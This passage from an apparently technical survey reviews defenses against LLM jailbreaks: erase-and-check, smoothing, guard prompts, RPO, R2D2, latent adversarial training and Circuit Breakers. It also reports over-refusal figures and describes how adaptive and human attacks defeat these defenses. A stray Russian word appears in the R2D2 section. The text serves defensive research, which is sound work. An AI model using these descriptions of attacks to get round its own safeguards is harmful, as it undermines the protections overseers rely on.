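Kumar and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee, which holds however the attacker finds the added text. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose that the filter flags a harmful request *P*, and an attacker adds a string of at most *d* tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly *P*, and the filter flags it. The string's content makes no difference. It follows that the share of harmful requests blocked under attack is at least the share that the filter flags without any attack. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests. Another, made by training the small classifier DistilBERT on AdvBench and harmless prompts, flagged all of 120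 AdvBench requests it had not seen. These shares are the certified detection rates. (With no misses in 120, the true miss rate could still be 2% or 3%, and it could be higher on requests unlike AdvBench's.)

The guarantee still holds in 2026 because it is a proof about the procedure and doesn't depend on the strength of current attacks. It covers additions of up to *d* tokens to requests that the filter already recognizes as harmful. It doesn't cover longer additions or harmful requests that an attacker has reworded so that the filter misses them. Zheng and colleagues' eight examples are much longer than the 20 tokens in the main test. A filter might well flag them anyway because they are openly harmful, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

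Other versions of the method cover text inserted anywhere in the prompt but require many more checks. For a prompt of 50 tokens, allowing for a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, including the original prompt. Allowing for one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes about 800. Allowing for three separate tokens at unknown positions takes about 21,000. With the DistilBERT filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to allow for six scattered tokens.

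Every check can also raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of flagging a harmless text, 20 checks would flag 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of harmless prompts, and 800 checks would flag about 98%. In practice the versions share most of their words, so their errors tend to coincide and the overall false-alarm rate grows more slowly. For 20 checks, it can range from 0.5% if the errors always coincide to 10% if they never do.

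The measured rates were lower than the independent calculation suggests. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%. When the method had to allow for insertions, the Llama 2 version's false alarms rose faster, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the larger number of checks. The DistilBERT version stayed below 2%, probably because its training included fragments of harmless prompts. But ChatGPT wrote the study's harmless test prompts, and results on borderline requests could be much worse.

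Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions without a certificate. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the rest of the prompt look most harmful, and caught more than 94% while flagging fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. Without any erasing, GCG strings of 12 to 20 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero. The team had optimized those strings against the filter alone, not the erasing procedures, so the 90% and 94% figures do not come from fully adaptive attacks.

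### Smoothing by meaning

Typos damage harmless requests and leave fluent attacks mostly intact, so some researchers change the wording while trying to preserve the meaning. Jain and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which ChatGPT paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the model. On Vicuna, paraphrasing reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without an attack. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without an attack. Paraphrasing can remove an attack string but can't make a model refuse a request it would answer without one, so it hardly helped Alpaca, which answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack.

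Answers to harmless AlpacaEval instructions became about 10% to 15% worse. Part of the loss may have occurred because ChatGPT sometimes answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

Jain and colleagues also showed that paraphrasing is vulnerable to an adaptive attack. With full access to a paraphraser built on Llama 2, they found an input that made it reproduce a chosen ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder against a paraphraser the attacker could not inspect. An attacker with a readable jailbreak would not need this method, because a good paraphrase keeps the story or argument that makes the model comply.

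Another of their defenses splits words into unusual tokens without changing the text. It reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of harmful requests with no attack added from 6% to 11%. Models seem to learn refusal from normally split text, so a defense that disturbs the input can also weaken the refusals it relies on.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) applies SmoothLLM's vote to several reworded versions of a prompt, using a trained component to choose the kinds of rewording. In tests with three models, three attacks and two sets of ordinary instructions, the paper claims a better balance between robustness and usefulness than the other defenses it compared. Rewording probably distorts harmless requests less than typos do, and it may remove phrasing that a jailbreak depends on. But the vote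 still fails if most of the reworded versions jailbreak the model, and an attacker can search for prompts that survive rewording, much as Zheng and colleagues searched for ones that survive typos.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defense that perturbs the prompt and then repairs it. The paper guarantees a probability that the defense succeeds, and claims that it balances harmlessness and helpfulness better than other defenses. The repair should help harmless users, but it may also restore a readable jailbreak.

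### Certificates based on the number of edits

Another kind of certificate covers attacks that change up to a set number of tokens, much as the image certificates cover attacks that change each pixel by up to a set amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) divides a prompt into structural tokens and tokens that carry its meaning. It then runs a classifier on many versions of the prompt, each with only a random selection of the second kind, and combines the verdicts.

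If a prompt has *n* meaningful tokens, the classifier sees *k* of them at a time, and the attacker has changed *r*, then the probability that a version contains none of the changed tokens is

*P*₀ = C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The attacker can change the verdict only on versions that contain a changed token, which make up a share 1 − *P*₀ of all versions. So if the classifier flags a share *s* of the versions of the original harmful prompt, it still flags a share of at least *s* − (1 − *P*₀) after the attack. The majority verdict is safe if this is more than one half.

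The table shows the most changes this argument can cover for a prompt with 50 meaningful tokens, even if the classifier correctly flags every fragment of the original.

| Tokens shown at a time | *P*₀ with five changed tokens | Most changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 31% | 3 |
| 5 | 58% | 6 |

Showing the classifier fewer tokens protects against more changes but makes its task harder, as the paper acknowledges. To withstand six changes in this example, the classifier must recognize a harmful request from five of its 50 meaningful tokens. Five tokens from a toxicologist's question could easily look the same, so a classifier strict enough to flag the harmful fragments would probably refuse many harmless requests. The proof holds for an attacker who changes a few tokens of a request the classifier already recognizes, but someone writing a fluent jailbreak can replace all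 50.

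## Prompts that tell the model to be careful

A guard prompt is text that the developer adds to the model's input, urging the model to refuse harmful requests. Unlike filters and smoothing, which act on the user's words before the model reads them, it leaves those words unchanged. It needs no retraining or second model and adds little computation.

### Reminders, examples and priorities

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) puts the user's message between two reminders. The first tells the model to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats this. A single reminder, before or after the message, worked less well than the pair.

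The team took its attacks from a public website of jailbreak prompts, kept the 58 that worked more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT, and combined each with ten harmful instructions. The reminders reduced the share of successful attempts on ChatGPT from 67.21% to 19.34%. Dropping the prompts that rarely worked raised the 67.21% figure.

An in-context defense shows the model examples of refusals instead of describing them. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), Wei, Wang and colleagues started each conversation with one or two sample exchanges in which a user makes a harmful request and the model declines. The samples don't have to resemble the request that follows.

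*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a reminder tells the model that safety matters but not whether it matters more than helpfulness. The paper's prompt states that safety comes first and gives two examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. In both, the model first writes a short note, which the developer can hide from the user, on whether answering would break the rule. Across 1,000 combinations of jailbreaks and harmful questions, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 66.4% of the time with no defense, 28.1% with a self-reminder and 3.6% with goal prioritization.

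A second version trains the model to put either safety or helpfulness first, as instructed, so the developer later needs only a short instruction to prioritize safety. It reduced attack success on Llama 2 13B to 6.6%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary training on jailbreaks paired with refusals. But the training includes harmful answers for cases where the model is told to put helpfulness first, and an attacker could try to imitate those instructions.

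### What RPO optimizes

A program can also search for the guard text. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, wrote the search behind RPO as two nested problems. Let *x* be a harmful request, *A*(*x*) the set of jailbreaks the attacker can make from it, and *p* the guard text. For a given *p*, the attacker chooses

*x*′ = the member of *A*(*x*) that minimizes −log *P*(harmful reply | *x*′, *p*),

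and the developer chooses *p* to minimize

−log *P*(refusal | *x*′, *p*).

The attacker therefore picks the jailbreak that makes a harmful reply most probable, and the developer picks the text that makes a refusal most probable against that jailbreak. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training for images has the same structure, but it adjusts all the model's parameters, while RPO adjusts only 20 tokens.

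The program worked on Llama 2 7B with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks. It repeated two steps:

1. Every 50 rounds, it generated new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current guard text and chose the most effective attack for each request.
2. In every round, it used gradients to find promising replacements for tokens in the guard text, tried a random sample of them, and kept the one that made refusals most probable.

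The second step is much like GCG with the aim reversed. After 500 rounds, Zhou and colleagues placed the finished guard text after the user's message. The text had faced only about ten sets of new attacks, all of three known kinds, which is a small part of what a real attacker could try.

*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also optimizes guard text against attacks but puts it before the user's message. According to Zhou and colleagues, the method optimizes only against GCG, which may limit its effect on other attacks.

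### Results against existing attacks

The table gives attack success rates without and with each defense, from the papers that introduced them.

| Guard prompt | Attacks | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 58 copied jailbreaks | 20.0% → 4.7% | 14.2% → 5.0% | 86.7% → 69.6% |
| Two sample refusals | PAIR | 20% → 2% | 26% → 2% | 59% → 48% |
| Goal prioritization | 50 jailbreaks of several kinds | 48.3% → 3.1% | 21.0% → 2.5% | 64.5% → 20.8% |
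| RPO | PAIR | 50% → 6% | 4% → 0% | 82% → 16% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because the papers used different requests and judged success differently. Even with no defense, PAIR succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 26% of the time in one paper and 4% in another.

Self-reminders and sample refusals helped Vicuna much less than the other two models. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's lack of safety training, since a reminder can only strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. RPO did better against PAIR on Vicuna, but it only reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 79% to 70%, even though its training included jailbreaks of that kind.

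RPO's results also depended heavily on the benchmark. The GPT-4 figures in the table come from JailbreakBench, the source of the three attacks used in the optimization. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was much smaller on HarmBench, which has a wider range of harmful requests. On that benchmark, RPO reduced PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Averaged over six attacks, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4 and from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna.

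Later tests of the simpler guard prompts found smaller effects. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested five newer attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Self-reminders reduced attack success by an average of 18.1% in relative terms, and in-context refusals reduced it by 12.1%. Xie and colleagues' figures for Vicuna and ChatGPT imply an average reduction of about 45%. Part of the difference may be because Luo and Han allowed up to 80 attempts per request and counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt worked.

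The evidence on newer models comes from diffusion language models, an unusual design that fills in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) attacked three of them. With a self-reminder in place, the attack still succeeded 69.5% to 72.0% of the time on HarmBench. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded more often with the reminder than without it. The attack relies on the gaps the model has to fill, so these results may not carry over to ordinary chatbots.

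### Guard prompts and harmless requests

Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT on GLUE, a set of short language tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and on summarization, translation and question answering. Most scores hardly changed. The largest fall, from 72.90% to 69.03%, was in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The team suggests the guarded model chose the noncommittal answer more often.

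Wei and colleagues found little change on GLUE and MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested RPO on MT-Bench and MMLU, a test of knowledge. RPO reduced GPT-3.5's MT-Bench score from 8.32 to 7.81 and Vicuna's from 6.57 to 5.96, but had almost no effect on MMLU scores.

All three papers tested general ability, not borderline requests. A model that refused to say where to buy a can of coke would lose no points on GLUE. Wei and colleagues still write that their defense avoids the false positives that filters produce, and Zhou and colleagues that RPO causes no unnecessary refusals, but neither paper gives a refusal rate on a test set such as XSTest. Xie and colleagues more cautiously concede that they could not assess every kind of query and that the reminder made ChatGPT talk more about its own responsibility.

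Zhang and colleagues compared models' answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. Goal prioritization reduced ChatGPT's win rate from 97% to 96% on AlpacaEval and from 96.3% to 87.5% on a second set of questions. On that second set, Vicuna 7B fell from 72.5% to 50.0% and Llama 2 7B from 83.8% to 63.8%. Win rates fall both when answers get worse and when the model refuses, so they don't give a false refusal rate, but they do show a substantial loss of quality in the smaller models.

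Röttger and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that guard text can cause false refusals. They tested Llama 2 with and without Meta's original system prompt, which stressed safety. Adding the system prompt made the model fully refuse 60 more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The increase might be smaller with other wording or a less cautious model, but it is large enough that a developer can't infer a low false refusal rate from good GLUE scores.

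A more recent study, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), measured accuracy, over-refusal and cost for 11 defenses of several kinds. Most of them significantly reduced accuracy, particularly on questions about health and law. Harmless users are also likely to ask borderline questions in those fields.

### Adaptive attacks on guard prompts

The papers that proposed these defenses tested them against adaptive attacks, but mostly weak ones. Xie and colleagues wrote two messages telling ChatGPT to ignore outside instructions, and reported that the self-reminder generally still worked. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive test raised attack success on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%. Zhou and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR against prompts that already contained the RPO text. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%, while on Llama 2 both stayed at zero.

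Wei and colleagues found that guard prompts were weaker. They ran GCG and AutoDAN for 100 steps each and kept the sample refusals in the prompt throughout the search. The table averages the attack success rates over Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen.

| Guard prompt | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 67% |
| Self-reminder | 55% | 64% |
| Two sample refusals | 40% | 44% |

The refusals still reduced attack success by more than a third, but a defense that fails 40% of the time after a short search gives little protection. The stronger attacks by Zheng and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues also got past guard prompts, and those by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without prompt-based defenses.

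Zhou and colleagues' theory allows for this outcome. They derive a guarantee for attackers no stronger than those used in the optimization, and write that protection may degrade against stronger ones. (In the printed formula, the guarantee improves as stronger attackers become more likely, probably because of a sign error.) RPO looked robust in their adaptive test only because the attackers in that test were too weak.

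### Why guard text is easy to outweigh

The model reads the guard text and the attacker's text as parts of one input, and both affect the reply. Nothing forces the model to follow the guard text when the two conflict. A detector, by contrast, can block a reply even if the attacker has gotten the model to write it.

Wei and colleagues offer a simple model of the conflict. They treat a language model as a mixture of a harmful one, with weight *λ*, and a safe one, with weight 1 − *λ*. Each example of a harmful answer in the prompt multiplies the odds of the harmful one by at least e^Δ, where Δ measures how differently the two would reply. Each refusal divides the odds by at least as much. If both kinds of example have exactly this effect, and the attacker supplies *m* harmful answers while the developer supplies *k* refusals, then

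odds of the harmful model = *λ*/(1 − *λ*) × e^(Δ(*m* − *k*)).

With *λ* = 1% and Δ = 1, the attacker needs five harmful examples for a better than even chance of success if the developer adds no refusals, and seven if the developer adds two. The attacker can offset each added refusal with only one more harmful example.

Wei and colleagues also tested harmful examples against example refusals on Vicuna. With one harmful example, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with no defense and 1% of the time with two refusals in the prompt. With ten, it succeeded 87% and 56% of the time. Ten harmful examples therefore worked better against two refusals than five did against no defense (45%). The developer could add more refusals, but too many might also teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

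An attacker can overcome the guard text without adding a large amount of text. In one test by Xie and colleagues, the attacker tried to extract email addresses with a prompt that included a fake acknowledgment from the model. The reminder reduced this attack's success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0% for the more common kind of address, while it reduced a simpler jailbreak's success rate from 62.6% to 21.0%.

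An attacker who can't see the guard prompt can also search for text that works despite it, just as they would with any other model. The guard prompt stays the same in every trial, so any attack that succeeds has already overcome it.

### Whether guard prompts still deter casual misuse

Many people who try a jailbreak copy one from a website and give up after a few failures. Guard prompts work best against these attackers. In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), a self-reminder reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 from 51.3% to 35.9%. Plain harmful requests succeeded about as often with the same reminder, so copying a jailbreak no longer gave much advantage. The reminder had less effect on naturally worded rewrites of harmful requests.

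Safety training has since made some of this protection redundant. Luo and Han tried three well-known prompts that give the model an unrestricted persona, and each worked on at most 1% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, even with no added defense. Harmful requests without a persona prompt worked more often. People can copy newer jailbreaks just as easily, and the small average reductions Luo and Han measured suggest that a reminder stops few of them.

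A guard prompt may still be worthwhile for a developer who runs an older or smaller model without a detector, if the model has had some safety training. Before adding one, the developer should test the model on a set of borderline prompts with and without it, since even a guard prompt of a few sentences can make a model refuse many harmless requests.

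## Training models to refuse under attack

Guard prompts rely on the model's existing tendency to refuse, which a developer can strengthen with further training. The developer searches for inputs that draw out a harmful reply, trains the model to refuse them, and repeats the process. This resembles the min-max training of image classifiers.

Most methods of this kind minimize two losses. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes them as an adversarial loss, which trains the model to respond harmlessly even to the strongest jailbreaks found, and a utility loss, which preserves the model's usefulness. Without the utility loss, a model could reach a very low adversarial loss by refusing everything.

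### R2D2

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced both the benchmark and a training defense called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). They chose GCG as the simulated attacker, but GCG took 20 minutes to produce one string for a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them throughout training, instead of starting again each time. It works as follows:

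1. At each step, the program draws eight prompts from the pool and improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model.
2. It then updates the model to refuse those prompts, while also training it on harmless conversations.
3. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

For an attack prompt *x*, the loss is

−log(1 − *P*(harmful reply | *x*)) − log *P*(refusal | *x*) + ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.

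The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes one fixed refusal sentence more likely. The harmless conversations come from UltraChat, a large collection of instructional chats.

After 500 steps on the open model Mistral 7B, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The R2D2 model resisted every attack tested better than a similar model trained without R2D2, but the improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers may have to train against several different attacks. To check usefulness, they также measured the model on MT-Bench, where it scored 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. They took this to mean that the model had kept its general performance.

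### Attacks on embeddings and activations

GCG is slow because it has to search through combinations of tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) have the simulated attacker change embeddings instead of text. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the attacker may shift each embedding by up to a limit *ε*. Nobody could type the resulting input into a chatbot, but the attacker can find it quickly using gradients. One such attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 attack.

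Their first method, CAT, minimizes

−log *P*(safe reply | *x* + *δ*) + log *P*(harmful reply | *x* + *δ*) − log *P*(good reply | harmless prompt),

where *δ* is the allowed shift that makes the harmful reply most probable. The second method, CAPO, uses no harmless data. It compares the trained model with the original one. Let *h* be the increase in the log odds of the safe reply over the harmful one, from the original model without an attack to the trained model under attack. CAPO minimizes

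(*h* − 1/(2*β*))².

With *β* = 0.25, the target for *h* is 2, so the goal is to multiply the odds of the safe reply by e², or about 7.4. Going past that target doesn't lower the loss, which limits how far the model drifts toward refusing everything.

The results varied by model. On the first 40 HarmBench test requests, CAT reduced GCG's success rate against Mistral 7B from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to zero, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO reduced all three success rates to zero on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, though an attack with a true success rate of 5% would still fail on all 40 requests about one time in eight. Training with CAPO's loss but without the simulated attack brought almost no robustness.

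Latent adversarial training makes the same kind of change deeper in the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, hypothesized that a model represents more abstract features in its activations than in its input, so that training there would better remove the machinery behind harmful replies. If *f* stands for the model's earlier layers and *g* for its later ones, the attacker picks

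*δ* = the allowed change that minimizes *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), harmful reply),

and the developer adjusts the parameters to minimize

*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), refusal).

The team perturbed four layers at once and combined this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
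|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

These are standard attacks that weren't designed around the defense. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the model by hand and succeeded, though they found it relatively difficult.

### Circuit Breakers

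Circuit Breakers train a model to resist attacks without simulating an attacker. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a model must pass through certain internal states to write something harmful, whatever the prompt. If training disrupts those states, the developer does not have to anticipate the prompt.

The training data consist of harmful exchanges and a "retain set" of harmless ones. Let *r*₀(*x*) be the original model's activations on a text *x*, and *r*(*x*) those of the model in training. The two losses are

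rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*r*₀(*x*), *r*(*x*))) for harmful *x*,

retain loss = ‖*r*₀(*x*) − *r*(*x*)‖ for harmless *x*.

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss therefore turns harmful activations until they are at right angles to their original direction. The retain loss keeps harmless activations where they were. Over 150 training steps, the weight on the rerouting loss falls from *α* to *α*/2, and the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to *α*/2. The procedure takes 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When a jailbreak gets the finished model to begin a harmful reply, the text typically breaks down into nonsense.

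Zou and colleagues compared their method with R2D2 on Mistral 7B:

| | Mistral's chat model | R2D2 | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR success | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Success when attacker starts the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average over ten test conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Refusals of harmless WildChat requests | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

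R2D2 does slightly better than the other defense against GCG, the attack it trained on, and much worse against the other attacks. The averages make both defenses look stronger than they are, since an attacker would choose PAIR. Mistral's chat model scores 7.60 on MT-Bench here, while Mazeika and colleagues reported 6.5. The higher score makes R2D2's loss of quality look three times as large.

Zou and colleagues described Circuit Breakers as the first technique convincingly shown to significantly advance the frontier between capability and harmlessness. On these figures, Circuit Breakers do much better than R2D2 on almost every measure. But they refuse more harmless requests than the original model does, so they are not a Pareto improvement over it.

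### How many harmless requests the trained models refuse

The table lists the false refusal rates that the papers report. The first set has 40 harmless requests written in the style of HarmBench, such as asking for a story or for instructions on assembling a computer. The second has 500 nontoxic English requests from WildChat. GPT-4 wrote the third in the style of the harmful requests that Sheshadri and colleagues used for training.

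| Training | Base or comparison model | Harmless requests | Refused without it | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Zephyr 7B | HarmBench style | 0% | 57.5% |
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | WildChat | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| R2D2 | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4's | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| CAT | Phi-3-Mini | HarmBench style | 2.5% | 35% |
| CAT | Mistral 7B | HarmBench style | 0% | 0% |
| CAPO | Phi-3-Mini | HarmBench style | 2.5% | 10% |
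| Embedding and latent attacks | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4's | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Embedding and latent attacks | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's | 0% | 0.2% |
| Circuit Breakers | Mistral 7B | WildChat | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 8B | WildChat | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The three false refusal rates reported for R2D2 differ widely. The first two are for the model that Mazeika and colleagues released, and the third is for a version that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on Llama 2. The third rate alone would suggest that R2D2 rarely refuses harmless requests.

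The rise for Llama 2 under latent training is within the margin of error. Circuit Breakers nearly tripled the refusals of Llama 3, from about 11 requests in 500 to 31. Models trained with Circuit Breakers may refuse with nonsense instead of an apology, so Zou and colleagues counted refusals with a perplexity score as well as a search for refusal phrases. Both checks could still miss a fluent reply that is off topic. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), which proposes a form of latent training with a calibration step, reports that Circuit Breakers often produce replies inconsistent with or irrelevant to the user's question.

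### Why training against attacks causes false refusals

R2D2 refuses the prompt "Tell me a story" but answers "Could you please tell me a story?" Xhonneux and colleagues trace this to the training data. Harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands, so a model can reduce its adversarial loss by refusing commands on any topic. Harmless training data would correct this only if it contained enough similarly phrased commands, and UltraChat, the harmless data used for R2D2, evidently did not.

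If the model has learned to refuse a particular style of request, harmful requests in another style should succeed more often. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this when they chatted with R2D2, but their measurements are less clear. R2D2 gave harmful replies to 12.5% of 40 politely reworded HarmBench requests, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr without R2D2 training. Zou and colleagues had measured 16.5% for R2D2 on HarmBench requests in their original wording, so polite rewording did not clearly make harmful replies more likely.

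The usual tests of usefulness missed the refusals. Chatbots wrap each user message in a template of markers that show who is speaking. Researchers commonly use the template when they test safety and leave it out when they test knowledge, so a model can refuse questions with the template but answer them well without it. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while Zephyr without either defense refused none. MT-Bench uses the template, but its questions are not worded like HarmBench's.

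A second cause is the balance between the losses. In CAT's loss, log *P*(harmful reply) has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss further by making an improbable harmful reply even less probable. This can outweigh the benefit of answering harmless prompts well. Xhonneux and colleagues found that when training pushed this term too low, models generally stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore cut the term off at a set value and used seven harmless examples for every harmful one. R2D2's version of the term has a limit, since it approaches zero as the harmful reply becomes improbable, but when they tried it in their own method, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

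### Varying the data and the strength of the attack

Several experiments show what happens when a developer changes these ingredients, although they track general ability instead of false refusals.

Zou and colleagues normally include correct refusals in Llama 3's retain set, so that training preserves the model's existing way of refusing. Leaving these out reduced average attack success from 2.5% to 0.6%, but also lowered the MT-Bench score. Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so its activations on them are often not those of a model writing something harmful. The team therefore removed the requests from the harmful data and kept only the harmful replies. This was more clearly an improvement, reducing average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5% with hardly any effect on MT-Bench.

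Models trained on one category of harm resisted attacks in that category well, but training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on a broad one. Developers therefore need to anticipate which subjects attackers will ask about, though they may not need to anticipate the prompts themselves.

Zou and colleagues used UltraChat and XSTest as harmless data. This probably helps with innocent questions such as how to kill a computer process, but a low refusal rate on XSTest would then be weak evidence about the trained model. WildChat remains a fair test, and Llama 3's refusals still rose on it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 alternately on attacks and on UltraChat's replies. With Llama 3, they instead penalized changes in the model's predictions on UltraChat, and they generally found that this preserved performance better.

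Xhonneux and colleagues measured the effect of attack strength by training seven versions of Gemma, a small Google model, with CAPO. They varied *ε* and *β* and compared each version's MMLU score with how poorly GCG could optimize against it. Greater robustness went with lower scores. At one end were highly robust models with an MMLU score of zero. Guessing would score about 25%, so these models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. At the other end were models slightly more capable than the original but easier to attack. Raising *β* from 0 to 0.5, which asks for a smaller margin between safe and harmful replies, raised the MMLU score from about 25% to 38% and made GCG's task much easier. (The paper's main text also associates a larger *ε* with more robustness and less ability. Its appendix has the direction reversed, apparently by mistake.)

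This is a trade-off within one method and one small model. Changing the method can improve both measures. On Phi-3-Mini, GCG attacks succeeded 0% of the time with CAPO and 5% with CAT, and the model refused 10% of harmless requests with CAPO and 35% with CAT.

### Re-tests by other attackers

R2D2 did not withstand attacks whose prompt structure was chosen to exploit a gap in its training. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found that their attacks that had worked on other models had limited effect on R2D2. They noticed that its training had used one prompt structure, a request followed by an optimized string. A prompt with a different structure succeeded 90% of the time, and adding a random search raised this to 100%.

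Xhonneux and colleagues later ran the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues against models trained with CAT and CAPO. It never succeeded, although it had always succeeded against the original Phi-3-Mini. But Xhonneux's team used the published commands, and no one had redesigned the attack to target continuous training, as Andriushchenko's team had done for R2D2.

The first re-test of Circuit Breakers used attacks that can change embeddings by any amount. Zou and colleagues had reported that such attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these rates suspiciously low because unlimited attacks nearly always work in other fields. They raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by using a better search and starting point. When they also generated 20 replies per request and counted an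 attack as successful if any reply was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

Continuous training, a rival method that Schwinn helped develop, does no better on this test. In Xhonneux and colleagues' results, an unlimited embedding attack breaks all of their models too. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that the attack is realistic only for open models. For commercial models, it mainly shows that the original test was too weak. The later attack by Nasr and colleagues also succeeded in every HarmBench case. It is stronger evidence because it used actual text, though they too had information that customers usually lack.

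Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave attackers no such information. Experienced red-teamers at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI developers, chatted with defended versions of Llama 3 8B over several messages. They attempted 240 HarmBench requests, for up to 30 minutes each. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The team also ran six automated single-message attacks with standard settings and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

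| Defense | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, which trains on the model's written output | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | not tested | 70.4% |

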